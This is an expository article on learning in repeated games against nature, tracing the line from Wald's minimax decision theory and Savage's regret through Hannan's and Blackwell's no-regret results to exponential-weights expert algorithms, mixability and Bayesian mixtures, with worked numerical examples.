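# Learning in games against nature: adversarial online learning, game-theoretic probability and infra-Bayesian regret bounds

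## What is a game against nature, and what did Wald's version leave out?

A game against nature is a decision problem described as a two-player game. One player chooses an act. The other, nature, supplies the facts that determine the act's result, such as tomorrow's weather or the share of defective shells in a shipment. Nature has no goals, and calling the problem a game means only that the decision-maker has no probability distribution for those facts and looks for a guarantee that holds whatever they turn out to be. Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a Vienna-trained mathematician who became a statistician in New York, rebuilt statistical theory around this idea between 1939 and 1950.

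Wald's game lasts one round. In three later theories, nature is still the opponent but the game continues, so the player can learn from earlier rounds. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, compares a forecaster with whichever adviser did best in hindsight. Game-theoretic probability, developed by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, starts with a bettor who tries to get rich at the odds offered. In infra-Bayesian learning theory, the player describes the environment with a set of probability distributions and guards against the worst one. All three theories use ideas that Wald and his first critics developed.

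### Acts, states and risk

An act is anything the decision-maker can choose, and a state specifies everything else that affects the result. Each pair of an act and a state has a loss, a number the decision-maker wants to keep small. Two acts and two states are enough to show most of what follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Act B | 6 | 7 | 7 |

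Neither act is better in both states. The minimax rule is to choose the act whose largest loss is smallest, which here means B. (Authors who count rewards instead of losses speak of the maximin rule: choose the act whose smallest reward is largest.)

The problem becomes statistical when the decision-maker can look at data before acting. Suppose a test reports the state correctly nine times in ten, whichever state is true. A decision rule assigns an act to each possible report, and its risk function gives its expected loss in each state. Playing A after a report of state 1 and B after a report of state 2 has an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in state 1 and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 in state 2. Doing the reverse has expected losses of 5.4 and 9.7. These are higher in both states, so the reversed rule is inadmissible, meaning that another rule does at least as well in every state and better in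 at least one. Under a randomized decision rule, the decision-maker picks an ordinary rule at random with fixed probabilities, and the risk in each state is the average of the ordinary rules' risks, weighted by those probabilities.

Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, states the general problem. The data X come from an unknown distribution F, and the statistician knows only that F belongs to a certain class Ω. A weight function W(F, d) says how much it costs to reach decision d when F is true. The risk of a rule δ is then

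r(F, δ) = the expected value of W(F, δ(X)) when X has distribution F.

In general, no single rule δ minimizes the risk r(F, δ) for every F. Wald called a rule "best" if it minimizes the largest risk over all F in the class. He also considered averaging the risk, with weights expressing prior belief in each F, but set this aside because he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct the weights.

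Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds all the main concepts of decision theory in Wald's 1939 paper, which treated estimation and hypothesis testing as one kind of problem. Wald had earlier worked on geometry and economics, and had proved that Richard von Mises's infinite random sequences exist if one limits the rules for selecting terms from them. The comparison with games came later, and Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the first "game against Nature" to a 1945 paper, written after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published their book on games. In Wald's 1950 book, the risk included the cost of sampling, and the statistician could decide after each observation whether to take another. Because the statistician does not know nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as though nature were hostile, though he did not suppose that it is.

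### The minimax theorem and the least favourable prior

Von Neumann had proved the central theorem in 1928. Let the decision-maker choose acts with probabilities p and let nature choose states with probabilities q, and write L(p, q) for the expected loss. If the numbers of acts and states are finite, then

min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q).

On the left side, the decision-maker commits to p first and nature replies with the worst q. On the right side, nature commits to q first and the decision-maker makes the best reply. The decision-maker does at least as well moving second, so the right side cannot exceed the left. By the theorem, the two sides are equal when both players may randomize. Infinite classes of distributions need further conditions. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax rules exist under conditions weak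 enough to cover most of the problems in the statistical literature of the time.

The distribution q that attains the maximum on the right is the least favourable prior. It is the distribution against which even a decision-maker who knew q would do worst, and nobody has to believe it. In the table above, if state 2 has probability q, act A has an expected loss of 10q and act B has an expected loss of 6 + q. The smaller of these two numbers keeps rising until q = 1, where it equals 7. The least favourable prior therefore assigns probability 1 to state 2. The best reply to it is B, and the resulting loss of 7 equals the most that B can lose in either state. Randomizing gains nothing here, because any chance of playing A raises the expected loss in state 2.

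The prior can also help prove that a guarantee is the best possible. If a rule guarantees an expected loss of at most V, and under some prior no rule averages less than V, then no rule can guarantee less. Savage (1954) gives an example in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Of three numbered coins, either two are pennies and one is a dime, or two are dimes and one is a penny. The player must name the denomination of the odd one. A wrong answer loses 8, and the player may look at one coin for a loss of 1. A player who doesn't look can guess at random and guarantee an expected loss of 4. Looking at a coin fixed in advance is worse, with a guarantee of 5. But a player who inspects a coin chosen at random and names the opposite denomination errs only when that coin is the odd one. This has probability 1/3 in every state, so the expected loss is always 1 + 8/3 = 3⅔. Savage then gives the six possible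 states equal weight and checks that no act averages below 3⅔, so the guarantee cannot be improved.

So priors keep reappearing in a theory that was meant to do without them. Herbert Robbins, a statistician who later did much to extend Wald's work, thought this was the theory's chief interest. In *Statistical decision functions*, a review of Wald's book of the same name, Robbins (1951) singled out the theorem that, under very general conditions, for every rule there is a rule that is optimal for some prior and has no greater risk at any F. He saw little value in minimax rules. His example was estimating a coin's bias θ from N tosses, with squared error as the loss. The minimax estimate has the same risk, 1/[4(1 + √N)²], at every bias, while the observed frequency has risk θ(1 − θ)/N. For 100 tosses, the minimax estimate's risk is 0.0021, while the frequency's is 0.0025 when θ = 1/2, 0.0009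 when θ = 0.1 and 0.0001 when θ = 0.01. The minimax estimate has slightly lower risk for biases between about 0.29 and 0.71, an interval that shrinks as N grows, and higher risk outside it.

### Regret and its rivals

The A/B table shows a worse fault. With the test that is right nine times in ten, following the test's report risks 7.3 in state 2, and always playing B risks 7, so the minimax rule is to play B whatever the test shows. This would still be the minimax rule if the test were right 99.9 per cent of the time. Savage gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one brings a loss of 1, using a defective one a loss of 10, and using a sound one a gain of 1. Someone who minimizes the largest loss throws the ladder away, no matter how many inspections suggest that it is sound.

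In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage had already proposed measuring something else. For each state, take the smallest loss that any act could have achieved there, and subtract it from the losses in that column. The remainder is the regret, the part of the loss that the decision-maker could have avoided by knowing the state. (Savage himself called this quantity "loss", and thought "regret" too charged with emotion, but the second word stuck.)

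| Regret | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Act B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Minimax regret selects A if the decision-maker must choose one act outright, but randomizing now helps. Playing A with probability p gives an expected regret of 6(1 − p) in state 1 and 3p in state 2. The two are equal at p = 2/3, where both are 2. The least favourable prior puts probability 2/3 on state 2, and under it A and B each have expected regret 2, so no act does better. But the mixture's expected loss in state 2 is 9, whereas B guarantees a loss of at most 7.

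When the measure is regret, the test helps. A decision-maker who follows the report with probability 10/11, and ignores it and plays A with probability 1/11, has an expected regret of 6/11, or about 0.55, in both states, down from 2 without the test. Savage based his qualified defence of the rule on cases like this, where observations are easy to get and make the guaranteed regret acceptably small. Without observations, following the rule can be absurd. In 1954, someone using minimax regret would have flipped a fair coin to choose a side in an even-money bet on whether American cars would abandon the internal combustion engine by 1970, although any sensible person would have bet that they wouldn't. According to Giocoli, by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" and had moved to subjective probability.

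There were other rules besides Wald's. Laplace's old rule gives every state the same probability. Leonid Hurwicz's rule weighs each act's best and worst results by a "coefficient of optimism" α, which mixes the optimist's strategy with Wald's pessimistic one, as TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) put it. On the A/B table, Hurwicz's rule gives A when α is above 1/3 and B when it is below. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum published in 1954, compared the rules of Laplace, Wald, Hurwicz and Savage by the axioms they satisfy. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had characterized his own rule earlier than Milnor, drawing on Herman Chernoff's axioms.

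None of the four satisfies every axiom on Milnor's list, and small changes to the A/B table bring out the failures.

- Take 7 off both losses in state 2, a windfall that no choice affects. Minimax loss switches from B to A, and so does Hurwicz's rule at α = 1/4.
- Describe state 2 as three separate states with identical losses. Laplace's averages go from 5 for A and 6.5 for B to 7.5 and 6.75, and the choice moves from A to B on a mere change of description.
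- Add an act C that loses 20 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The largest regrets become 8 for A, 6 for B and 20 for C, so minimax regret now prefers B to A, although C itself is out of the running.

The last of these cannot be fixed, because regret is always measured against a list of alternatives, and whoever draws up the list influences the recommendation.

### From classes of distributions to credal sets

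Later theories put Wald's class of distributions in a slightly different form. Suppose the decision-maker knows that the probability q of state 2 is either 0.2 or 0.5. At any value in between, an act's expected loss is an average of its expected losses at the two ends, so admitting those values cannot make its worst case any worse. One may therefore fill in the class with all mixtures of its members, and with their limits, and leave the one-round minimax problem as it was. This yields a credal set: a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which nature may use. (Over a long record the filling-in needs more care. Mixing "this coin for every toss" with "that coin for every toss" gives a doubt about which coin is in use, and not a third coin.)

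For q between 0.2 and 0.5, the worst expected loss is 5 for A and 6.5 for B, so the minimax rule selects A. A credal set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution. The set of all distributions expresses total ignorance, and with it the rule selects B again. Much of the pessimism that Wald's critics complained about therefore depends on the size of the credal set.

The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true distribution. A problem is realizable when the process producing the data satisfies one of the learner's hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, one of them must be the true one, whereas if a hypothesis is a credal set, the true distribution only has to lie inside it. Wald assumes realizability, since the statistician knows that F belongs to Ω. If the statistician has planned for q to be at most 0.5 but it is 0.8, act A has an expected loss of 8,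 which exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 5.

### One problem at a time

Wald's statistician learns in the sense that the decision depends on the sample, but only within a single problem with one fixed unknown F. The class Ω is given from outside, and the problem ends when the statistician decides. If the same kind of problem arises again with a new state, the rule doesn't specify how the earlier state relates to the new one.

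Statisticians noticed. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, recalls complaints from the late 1940s that the reigning methods ignored previous experience, and credits Robbins with two answers. The easier one dates from 1955. A clinic measures each patient by a count X, which has a Poisson distribution around the patient's true value θ. Robbins assumed that the true values are independent draws from one distribution, which nobody knows. For Poisson counts, θ times the probability of observing x equals (x + 1) times the probability of observing x + 1. It follows that one can estimate the average true value among patients who score x from the records alone:

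(x + 1) × (number of earlier patients scoring x + 1) ÷ (number scoring x).

Two patients at different clinics both score 5, so the standard estimate is 5 for each. If 100 patients at the first clinic have scored 5 and 200 have scored 6, the formula gives 6 × 200/100 = 12 for the first patient. If 1,000 patients at the second clinic have scored 5 and 500 have scored 6, it gives 6 × 500/1,000 = 3 for the second.

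Robbins's 1950 answer does not even assume that the true values are random. A statistician faces N unrelated problems. In each, an observation has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of either −1 or +1, and the statistician must decide which mean it has. Applying the best available test to each problem separately gives the wrong answer in 16 per cent of cases. Robbins let the cut-off for every problem depend on the average of all N observations, which shows roughly how many of the means are +1. For large N, the error rate falls to about 7 per cent if one in ten of the means is +1, but stays at 16 per cent if the split is even, which is the least favourable case. Neyman granted that some would find the procedure "revolting", because if it were used to inspect shoes, the verdict on one manufacturer's shoes would depend on the defects in a competitor's.

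Both answers still lean on a known distribution of the observation given the true value, and the second needs all the data before it gives a single verdict. Patients cannot wait for that. The physician, as Neyman remarks, must treat each one on the experience of those who came before. Take away the known distribution as well, and what remains is a bare sequence of moves between two players, from here on the learner and nature. In each round t = 1, 2, …, T:

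1. The learner, knowing all earlier rounds, chooses an act, or probabilities for the acts.
2. Nature produces the state, or outcome, of that round.
3. The learner pays the loss for that pair of act and state, and the round goes into the record.

Expert-advice learning, game-theoretic probability and infra-Bayesianism all build on this protocol, with additions such as a bettor or a nature that reacts to what the learner does. Wald's criterion alone does not require the learner to learn. Nature can choose state 2 in every round, so no strategy for the A/B table can guarantee a total loss below 7T. Always playing B guarantees a loss of at most 7T, so it is a minimax strategy for the whole sequence, even though its loss after 100 rounds of state 1 is 600 and A's would have been 0. Counting that 600 as a failure requires a comparator, a standard against which to measure the learner's total. The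 simplest is the total loss of the single act that did best on the states that occurred.

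## How can a learner do nearly as well as the best expert on every possible sequence?

A learner who must act in every round can do nearly as well as the best single act on any sequence of states that nature might produce, even though nobody knows which act was best until the game is over. The learner's best-action regret is that act's total payoff minus the learner's own. Several strategies keep this regret to at most a constant multiple of √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero as T grows. The first of these strategies came from statistics in the 1950s, and computer scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s.

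### Playing against the past

Robbins compared his procedure for many unrelated problems, in which every cut-off depends on all the observations, with the envelope risk. This is the lowest average risk a statistician could reach by applying one rule to each problem separately, knowing what fraction of the means are +1 but not which ones. With enough problems, Robbins's procedure comes close to the envelope risk whatever the true means are. For other kinds of problem, Robbins had only a heuristic argument. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions*, which he published in 1955 with a former student, James Hannan, supplied a proof for the choice between any two known distributions.

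The envelope is simpler in the bare game between learner and nature, which has no noisy observations. In the A/B table, A loses 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while B loses 6 and 7. If q is the fraction of rounds in state 2, the envelope is the smaller of 10q and 6 + q, which is the average loss of the best single act in hindsight. It is also the loss that a Bayesian with prior probability q on state 2 would expect in one round. So q again plays the role of a prior, but here it is a frequency that nobody knows until the end.

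Hannan wanted to reach this envelope while seeing only the earlier rounds. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he traces the interest to a teacher at Michigan who rattled the coins in his pocket each day and challenged the class to estimate what was there. The teacher meant to show that Bayes's theorem was useless for this, and Hannan began to wonder how to pool information across the days. Robbins thought the problem became harder when the statistician had only the first part of the data. Hannan had also been an army weather forecaster in China, where forecasters looked up past days that resembled the present one and predicted whatever had usually followed.

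The obvious strategy of playing the act with the smallest total loss so far fails badly. Suppose the learner starts with A and breaks ties in favour of A, and nature produces state 2 whenever the learner is about to play A and state 1 whenever the learner is about to play B. The play then repeats every three rounds: A in state 2, B in state 1, A in state 2. The learner loses 10 + 6 + 10 = 26 in each cycle, whereas either act played throughout would have lost 20. Regret therefore grows by 2 per round on average, reaching 600 after 300 rounds.

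Hannan's remedy, published in 1957, was to make the chance of playing each act change gradually as the past totals change. One way is to add a random number to each act's past total and play the act with the smallest sum. Two acts with nearly equal totals then have nearly equal chances, so nature cannot predict which of them the learner will play. The random numbers must be large enough that a single round rarely changes the choice, yet small enough that the learner seldom picks an act whose total is far above the smallest. According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, Hannan's strategies bring the average regret over n rounds down to the order of 1/√n, uniformly over everything nature might do. Few people noticed the work, partly because of Hannan's cryptic notation, according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi.

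### Blackwell's geometry

David Blackwell, another American statistician, reached the same result starting from the minimax theorem, which concerns games whose payoff is a single number. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), he looked for a counterpart for games where each round yields several numbers. The learner in such a game wants the average payoff vector to end up in a target set S of acceptable vectors.

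*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example in which a learner can't guarantee hitting a target in one round but can bring its average payoff close to it over many. The learner picks x between 0 and 1, nature picks y between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair (x, y), and the target is the diagonal where x = y. A learner who saw y first could always hit the diagonal, but no x chosen in advance hits it for every y. If the payoff were a single number, the minimax theorem would rule out such a gap between moving first and moving second. In the repeated game, the learner can copy nature's previous move, and after T rounds the average x and the average y differ by at most 1/T.

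By Blackwell's theorem, if S is closed and convex, and the learner could answer every mixed move of nature, known in advance, with an expected payoff in S, then the learner can force the average payoff towards S without knowing nature's moves in advance. Suppose the average payoff so far, g, lies outside S, and let π be the point of S nearest to g. Consider the plane through π at right angles to the line from π to g. Every point of S lies on this plane or on the side away from g. The learner chooses probabilities that put the next round's expected payoff there too, whatever nature does. Such probabilities exist because a payoff's position relative to the plane is a single number, so the ordinary minimax theorem applies.

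Why does the average get closer? Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, gives the short calculation. Write d(n) for the distance from S after n rounds. The next payoff pulls the average by a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the way towards it, and because this payoff is expected to fall on the side of S, the cross term in the squared distance is zero or negative. What remains, in expectation, is

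(n + 1)² d(n + 1)² ≤ n² d(n)² + C,

where C depends only on how large the payoffs can be. So n² d(n)² grows by at most C per round, and the distance after n rounds is at most about √(C/n).

To apply this to regret, we use a payoff vector with one coordinate for each act, equal to the learner's loss in the round minus that act's loss. The average vector is then the average regret against each act, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. By Blackwell's plane construction, the learner plays each act with probability proportional to its regret so far if that regret is positive, and with probability zero otherwise. With N acts and losses between 0 and 1, C is at most N, so total regret after T rounds is at most √(NT). For ten acts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 316.

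Hannan proved the no-regret result first but did not see that approachability applied, which Blackwell pointed out. Abernethy and colleagues later proved the converse, that any algorithm with vanishing average regret for linear losses over a convex set can be turned into one that approaches Blackwell's targets. The two theories therefore have the same power.

### Experts and exponential weights

The modern form of the game replaces acts with experts. Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, credit it to Vovk in 1990 and to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1994, with a forerunner in the information theorist Thomas Cover in 1966. An expert is anything that issues advice: a person, a computer program, or a rule that recommends the same act for ever. In each round the N experts announce their advice, the learner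 chooses how to combine it, nature reveals the outcome, and the learner sees the loss of every expert, including those that the learner did not follow. (A learner who sees only its own loss faces a harder problem.)

The standard algorithm gives each expert a weight, which starts at 1. In each round, the learner follows one expert, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the learner multiplies each expert i's weight by exp(−η × the loss of i in that round), where η > 0 is the learning rate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists exponential weights, Hedge and weighted majority as names for this algorithm.

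With two experts and η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Experts' losses | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 and 1/4 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 1 and 0 | 0.80 |

The weights after round 3 are 1/2 and 1/4, so the first expert's probability drops back from 4/5 to 2/3. The learner has lost 1.63 in expectation and the better expert has lost 1, so the learner's regret is 0.63.

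The proof that regret stays small on every sequence uses the total weight as a potential, a single number that relates the learner's loss to the best expert's. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1. Let W(t) be the sum of the weights after round t, so that W(0) = N. Over T rounds, let L be the learner's total expected loss and L* the best expert's total loss.

1. In any round, the ratio W(t)/W(t − 1) is the average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts, taken with the learner's own probabilities.
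2. The logarithm of that average is at most −η × (the learner's expected loss) + η²/8. To see this, treat the logarithm as a function of η. At η = 0 its value is 0 and its slope is minus the learner's expected loss. Its second derivative is always the variance of the losses under some set of probabilities, and numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the error in the straight-line approximation is therefore at most (η²/2) × (1/4).
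3. Adding up all T rounds gives ln W(T) − ln N ≤ −ηL + η²T/8.
4. The total weight is at least the weight of the best expert alone, so ln W(T) ≥ −ηL*.
5. Put the last two together and divide by η:

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of not knowing at the start which expert to trust, and it falls as η rises. The second is the price of reacting to each round, and it grows with η. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is smallest:

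regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

With N = 10 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is 0.043, so a single mistake reduces an expert's weight by only 4 per cent. The bound is √(10,000 × 2.303/2) ≈ 107, about one hundredth of a unit of loss per round. A cruder estimate in step 2 gives the bound proved in *Adversarial online learning* (Kasy, 2025), √(2T ln N), which is 215 here. Both bounds are smaller than the 316 from Blackwell's strategy because they depend on the number of experts only through its logarithm.

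None of the five steps depends on how nature picks the losses. The proof only tracks the weights, and it holds for each individual sequence. The learner needs to know T to set η, however. A learner who doesn't know T can guess it, then double the guess and restart each time the game outlasts it, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

On the A/B table, the two acts' losses in a round never differ by more than 6. Only this difference matters, because adding the same amount to both losses changes neither the learner's probabilities nor its regret. The regret bound for 100 rounds is therefore 6 × √(100 × 0.693/2) ≈ 35. After 100 rounds of state 1, the learner's expected loss is at most about 35, whereas always playing B would have lost 600. After 100 rounds of state 2, its expected loss may be as high as 735, compared with the maximum of 700 that Wald's rule guarantees. But on every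 sequence of 100 rounds, the learner's expected loss is at most about 35 more than that of the better act.

### Why the learner must randomize, or average

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the learner does not randomize. One expert always predicts rain and another always predicts a dry day. Nature works out the learner's next prediction and produces the opposite weather, so the learner is wrong every day. One of the two experts is right each day, so the better one is wrong on at most half of the T days, and the learner's regret is at least T/2. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine therefore stress in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that every rule with Hannan's guarantee must randomize at least some of the time.

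A deterministic learner can still achieve a weaker guarantee. In the original Weighted Majority algorithm, the learner predicts whatever the weighted vote favours and halves the weight of each expert that was wrong. When the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. If the best expert has made m mistakes, its weight is (1/2)^m, so the total is at least that large. The learner therefore makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes. With ten experts, one of them perfect, the learner makes no more than 8 mistakes, however long the game lasts. But if the best expert errs on 40 per cent of the days, the bound allows the learner to err on nearly 100 per cent of them.

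Randomization fixes this because nature has to choose the weather before the learner's coin lands. Against the two stubborn experts, a learner who gives each of them probability 1/2 has an expected loss of 1/2 in each round, whatever nature does. The guarantee is then about expected loss, and over 10,000 rounds the actual number of mistakes typically differs from the expected number by up to 50 or so.

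If the loss is convex in the prediction, the learner doesn't need to randomize. Suppose the experts announce probabilities of rain and the loss is the squared error. The learner announces the weighted average of their forecasts, and by convexity the loss of the average is no greater than the average of the losses. The proof then applies to the learner's actual loss. Nature can no longer use the stubborn experts to trap the learner, because a forecast of 1/2 loses 1/4 whether or not it rains, while the better of the two experts loses at least 1/2 per round on average if nature keeps the days evenly split.

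### How close is the bound to the best possible?

When T and N are both large, no learner can guarantee regret noticeably less than √((T ln N)/2). For a small, fixed number of experts, a learner can do better. Cover solved the two-expert case exactly, and the best possible guarantee is about √(T/(2π)). For 10,000 rounds that is 40, compared with 59 for exponential weights.

According to *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026), exact strategies for more than two experts remained unknown for fifty years. Nick Gravin, Yuval Peres and Balasubramanian Sivan then solved the game with three experts and a random stopping time, and showed that no algorithm in the exponential-weights family attains the optimal constant. Their solution also has a surprising Bayesian interpretation. As Terenin and Negrea explain, the optimal learner follows each expert with the probability that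 this expert will finish best, calculated as if nature were playing its own optimal strategy. Nature's strategy for the whole game thus plays the role of Wald's least favourable prior.

Gravin and colleagues proposed a strategy for nature called COMB. It ranks the experts by their record so far and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experts in odd places do well in the next round; on tails, those in even places do. Gravin and colleagues conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for any number of experts, and later work confirmed this for four. For five experts, the explicit solution of September 2026 gives the exact positions in which COMB is optimal, and *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (2026) treats the version with a known T, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean. In October, *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and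 Drenska, 2026) proved that for six or more experts, no single strategy based on a fixed pattern of ranks is optimal from every position. To play optimally, nature has to change its pattern as the gaps between the experts change, for instance when one expert moves far ahead.

### Losses for which regret stops growing

Step 2 of the proof loses up to η²/8 in every round, and this is where the √T comes from. For some losses the learner can avoid it altogether. The target is a prediction whose loss satisfies, for every possible outcome,

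exp(−η × learner's loss) ≥ weighted average of exp(−η × expert's loss).

A loss is η-mixable if such a prediction exists for all experts' forecasts and all weights. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm keeps exponential weights and always makes a prediction of this kind. The total weight then shrinks in each round by at least the factor exp(−η × learner's loss), the sum in step 3 has no second term, and

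learner's total loss ≤ any expert's total loss + (ln N)/η

for every T. The learner needs no horizon and no tuning. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, add that if a loss is not η-mixable, no strategy can guarantee this bound. For a yes-or-no outcome the squared error is 2-mixable, so with ten experts the regret never exceeds (ln 10)/2 ≈ 1.15, after 10,000 rounds or after ten million.

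A single round with two equally weighted experts, one forecasting 0 and the other 1, shows how squared error and zero-one loss differ. For squared error with η = 2, the mixability condition allows the learner a loss of up to −½ ln((1 + e⁻²)/2) ≈ 0.283 on either outcome. A forecast of 1/2 loses 0.25, which is within that limit. For zero-one loss, where each prediction is either right or wrong, a learner who randomizes has an expected loss of at least 1/2 on one of the two outcomes. The condition allows less than 1/2 for every positive η (0.38 at η = 1), so zero-one loss is not mixable. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) extends this result to all V-shaped losses.

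The prediction that satisfies the condition need not be the weighted average of the forecasts. For squared error, averaging satisfies it only for η up to 1/2, which guarantees a regret of at most 2 ln N, four times the Aggregating Algorithm's bound. That algorithm instead computes the most loss the condition allows on each of the two outcomes, then picks the prediction whose loss is below the limit by the same amount on both.

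Chernov and Vovk also let the experts disagree about how to score forecasts. If ten experts each insist on being scored by both squared error and logarithmic loss, a single sequence of forecasts keeps the regret below (ln 20)/2 ≈ 1.5 for squared error and ln 20 ≈ 3.0 for logarithmic loss. They prove this using defensive forecasting, a method that grew out of betting.

### Bayes' rule without belief

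Under logarithmic loss, or log loss, a forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome loses −ln p. This loss is 1-mixable, and with η = 1 the Aggregating Algorithm becomes Bayesian averaging over the experts with a uniform prior. An expert's weight is exp(−total loss), which is the product of the probabilities the expert gave to the successive outcomes, known in statistics as the expert's likelihood. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the experts' posterior probabilities, and the learner's forecast is the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities.

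Over the whole sequence, the learner's forecasts give what happened a probability equal to the average of the N experts' probabilities for it. This average is at least 1/N times any one expert's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's regret, its extra loss compared with the best expert, is at most ln N. With unequal starting weights, the extra loss against expert i is at most the logarithm of 1 over that expert's starting weight.

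The argument does not assume that any of the experts describes the process correctly. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 100, and one expert always forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain while the other always forecasts 50. Their total losses are 77.8 and 69.3. The Bayesian mixture loses 70.0, within ln 2 ≈ 0.7 of the better expert. After the 100 days, the second expert's posterior probability is 99.98 per cent. This would be absurd as a belief that the second expert is right, since neither forecast matches the frequency of rain. But the guarantee uses it only as a weight, which is high because the second expert's total loss is smaller by 8.5.

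Data compression uses the same arithmetic. A code can describe a sequence of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so log loss measures the length of the description. *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) matches regret with redundancy, the number of extra bits a code uses because its designer did not know the source. A code designed for ten possible sources needs at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 extra bits for the entire message.

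For other losses, the resemblance to Bayes is looser. As Terenin and Negrea note, the learning rate makes exponential weights respond less to the data than Bayes' rule would. With η = 0.043, one mistake reduces an expert's weight only slightly, and this caution keeps regret down when nature may be adversarial.

### What if all the experts are poor?

Regret measures the learner's performance only relative to the best expert's. If the best of ten experts is wrong half of the time, the learner is guaranteed at most 5,107 expected mistakes over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. Kasy summarizes the theory as a guarantee that the learner does well "if anyone can do well", and asks whether the bound should console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day of its life before wringing its neck.

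Part of the answer is to add more experts, since the regret bound grows slowly with their number. Going from ten to a million raises the bound for 10,000 rounds from 107 to 263, although the learner then has a million weights to update. But with one expert for each of the 2^T possible sequences of wet and dry days, some expert is always perfect, ln N is T ln 2, and the bound is 0.59T, which is worse than the T/2 that guessing achieves. Low regret is therefore meaningful only when the class of experts is rich enough to contain a good one and small enough to learn from.

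An infinite class of experts can still be small in this sense. For example, every constant forecast θ between 0 and 1 can be an expert, with the starting weight spread evenly over the interval. Under log loss, the mixture's forecast after k rainy days out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The mixture gives any particular sequence with k rainy days out of T a probability of 1/(T + 1) divided by the number of such sequences. No single θ can give that sequence a probability greater than 1 divided by the same number. The regret is therefore at most ln(T + 1), or about 9.2 for 10,000 days. The best attainable regret grows as about half of ln T, according to the redundancy rates that Wu and colleagues report.

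For bounded losses, the usual method replaces the infinite class with finitely many experts. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) does this for prediction problems with a label set of any size. The minimax theorem then shows that a single rule for mixing these experts keeps regret within the value of the game on every sequence. Such proofs often require too many experts to compute with, so Terenin and Negrea return to a method close to Hannan's. Their experts are all the points of an interval, and the reward varies smoothly across it. In each round the learner simulates the rest of the game at random, adds the simulated rewards to the real ones so far, and plays the point with the highest total. If rewards never exceed β in size and change by at most λ per unit of distance, the regret is of order β√(T log(1 + λ)), which depends on the smoothness of the rewards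 instead of the number of experts.

Some experts are good only part of the time, and might forecast only when the wind is in the east, for example. Chernov and Vovk call them specialist or sleeping experts. For a mixable loss, they guarantee that the learner's total loss on the days when an expert is awake exceeds the expert's by at most (ln N)/η. The learner treats a sleeping expert as if it had made the learner's own forecast, and updates its weight accordingly. The days on which the expert sleeps then cancel out of the comparison, and the learner only needs to combine the forecasts of the experts who are awake. With ten experts and squared error, the learner's total loss exceeds the east-wind forecaster's by at most 1.15 on the east-wind days, and the same bound holds simultaneously for every other expert on the days when that expert is awake.

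The best expert may also change over time. To compete with a comparator that may switch experts five times in 10,000 rounds, the learner can treat every choice of experts and switching times as a separate expert. Ten original experts produce about 5 × 10²³ of these, but the logarithm of that number is only 55, so the bound rises from 107 to 522. Mark Herbster and Warmuth showed in 1998 how to get nearly the same guarantee with just ten weights. After each round, every expert gives a small fixed share of its weight to the others, so an expert with a long bad record can still recover within a few dozen good rounds.

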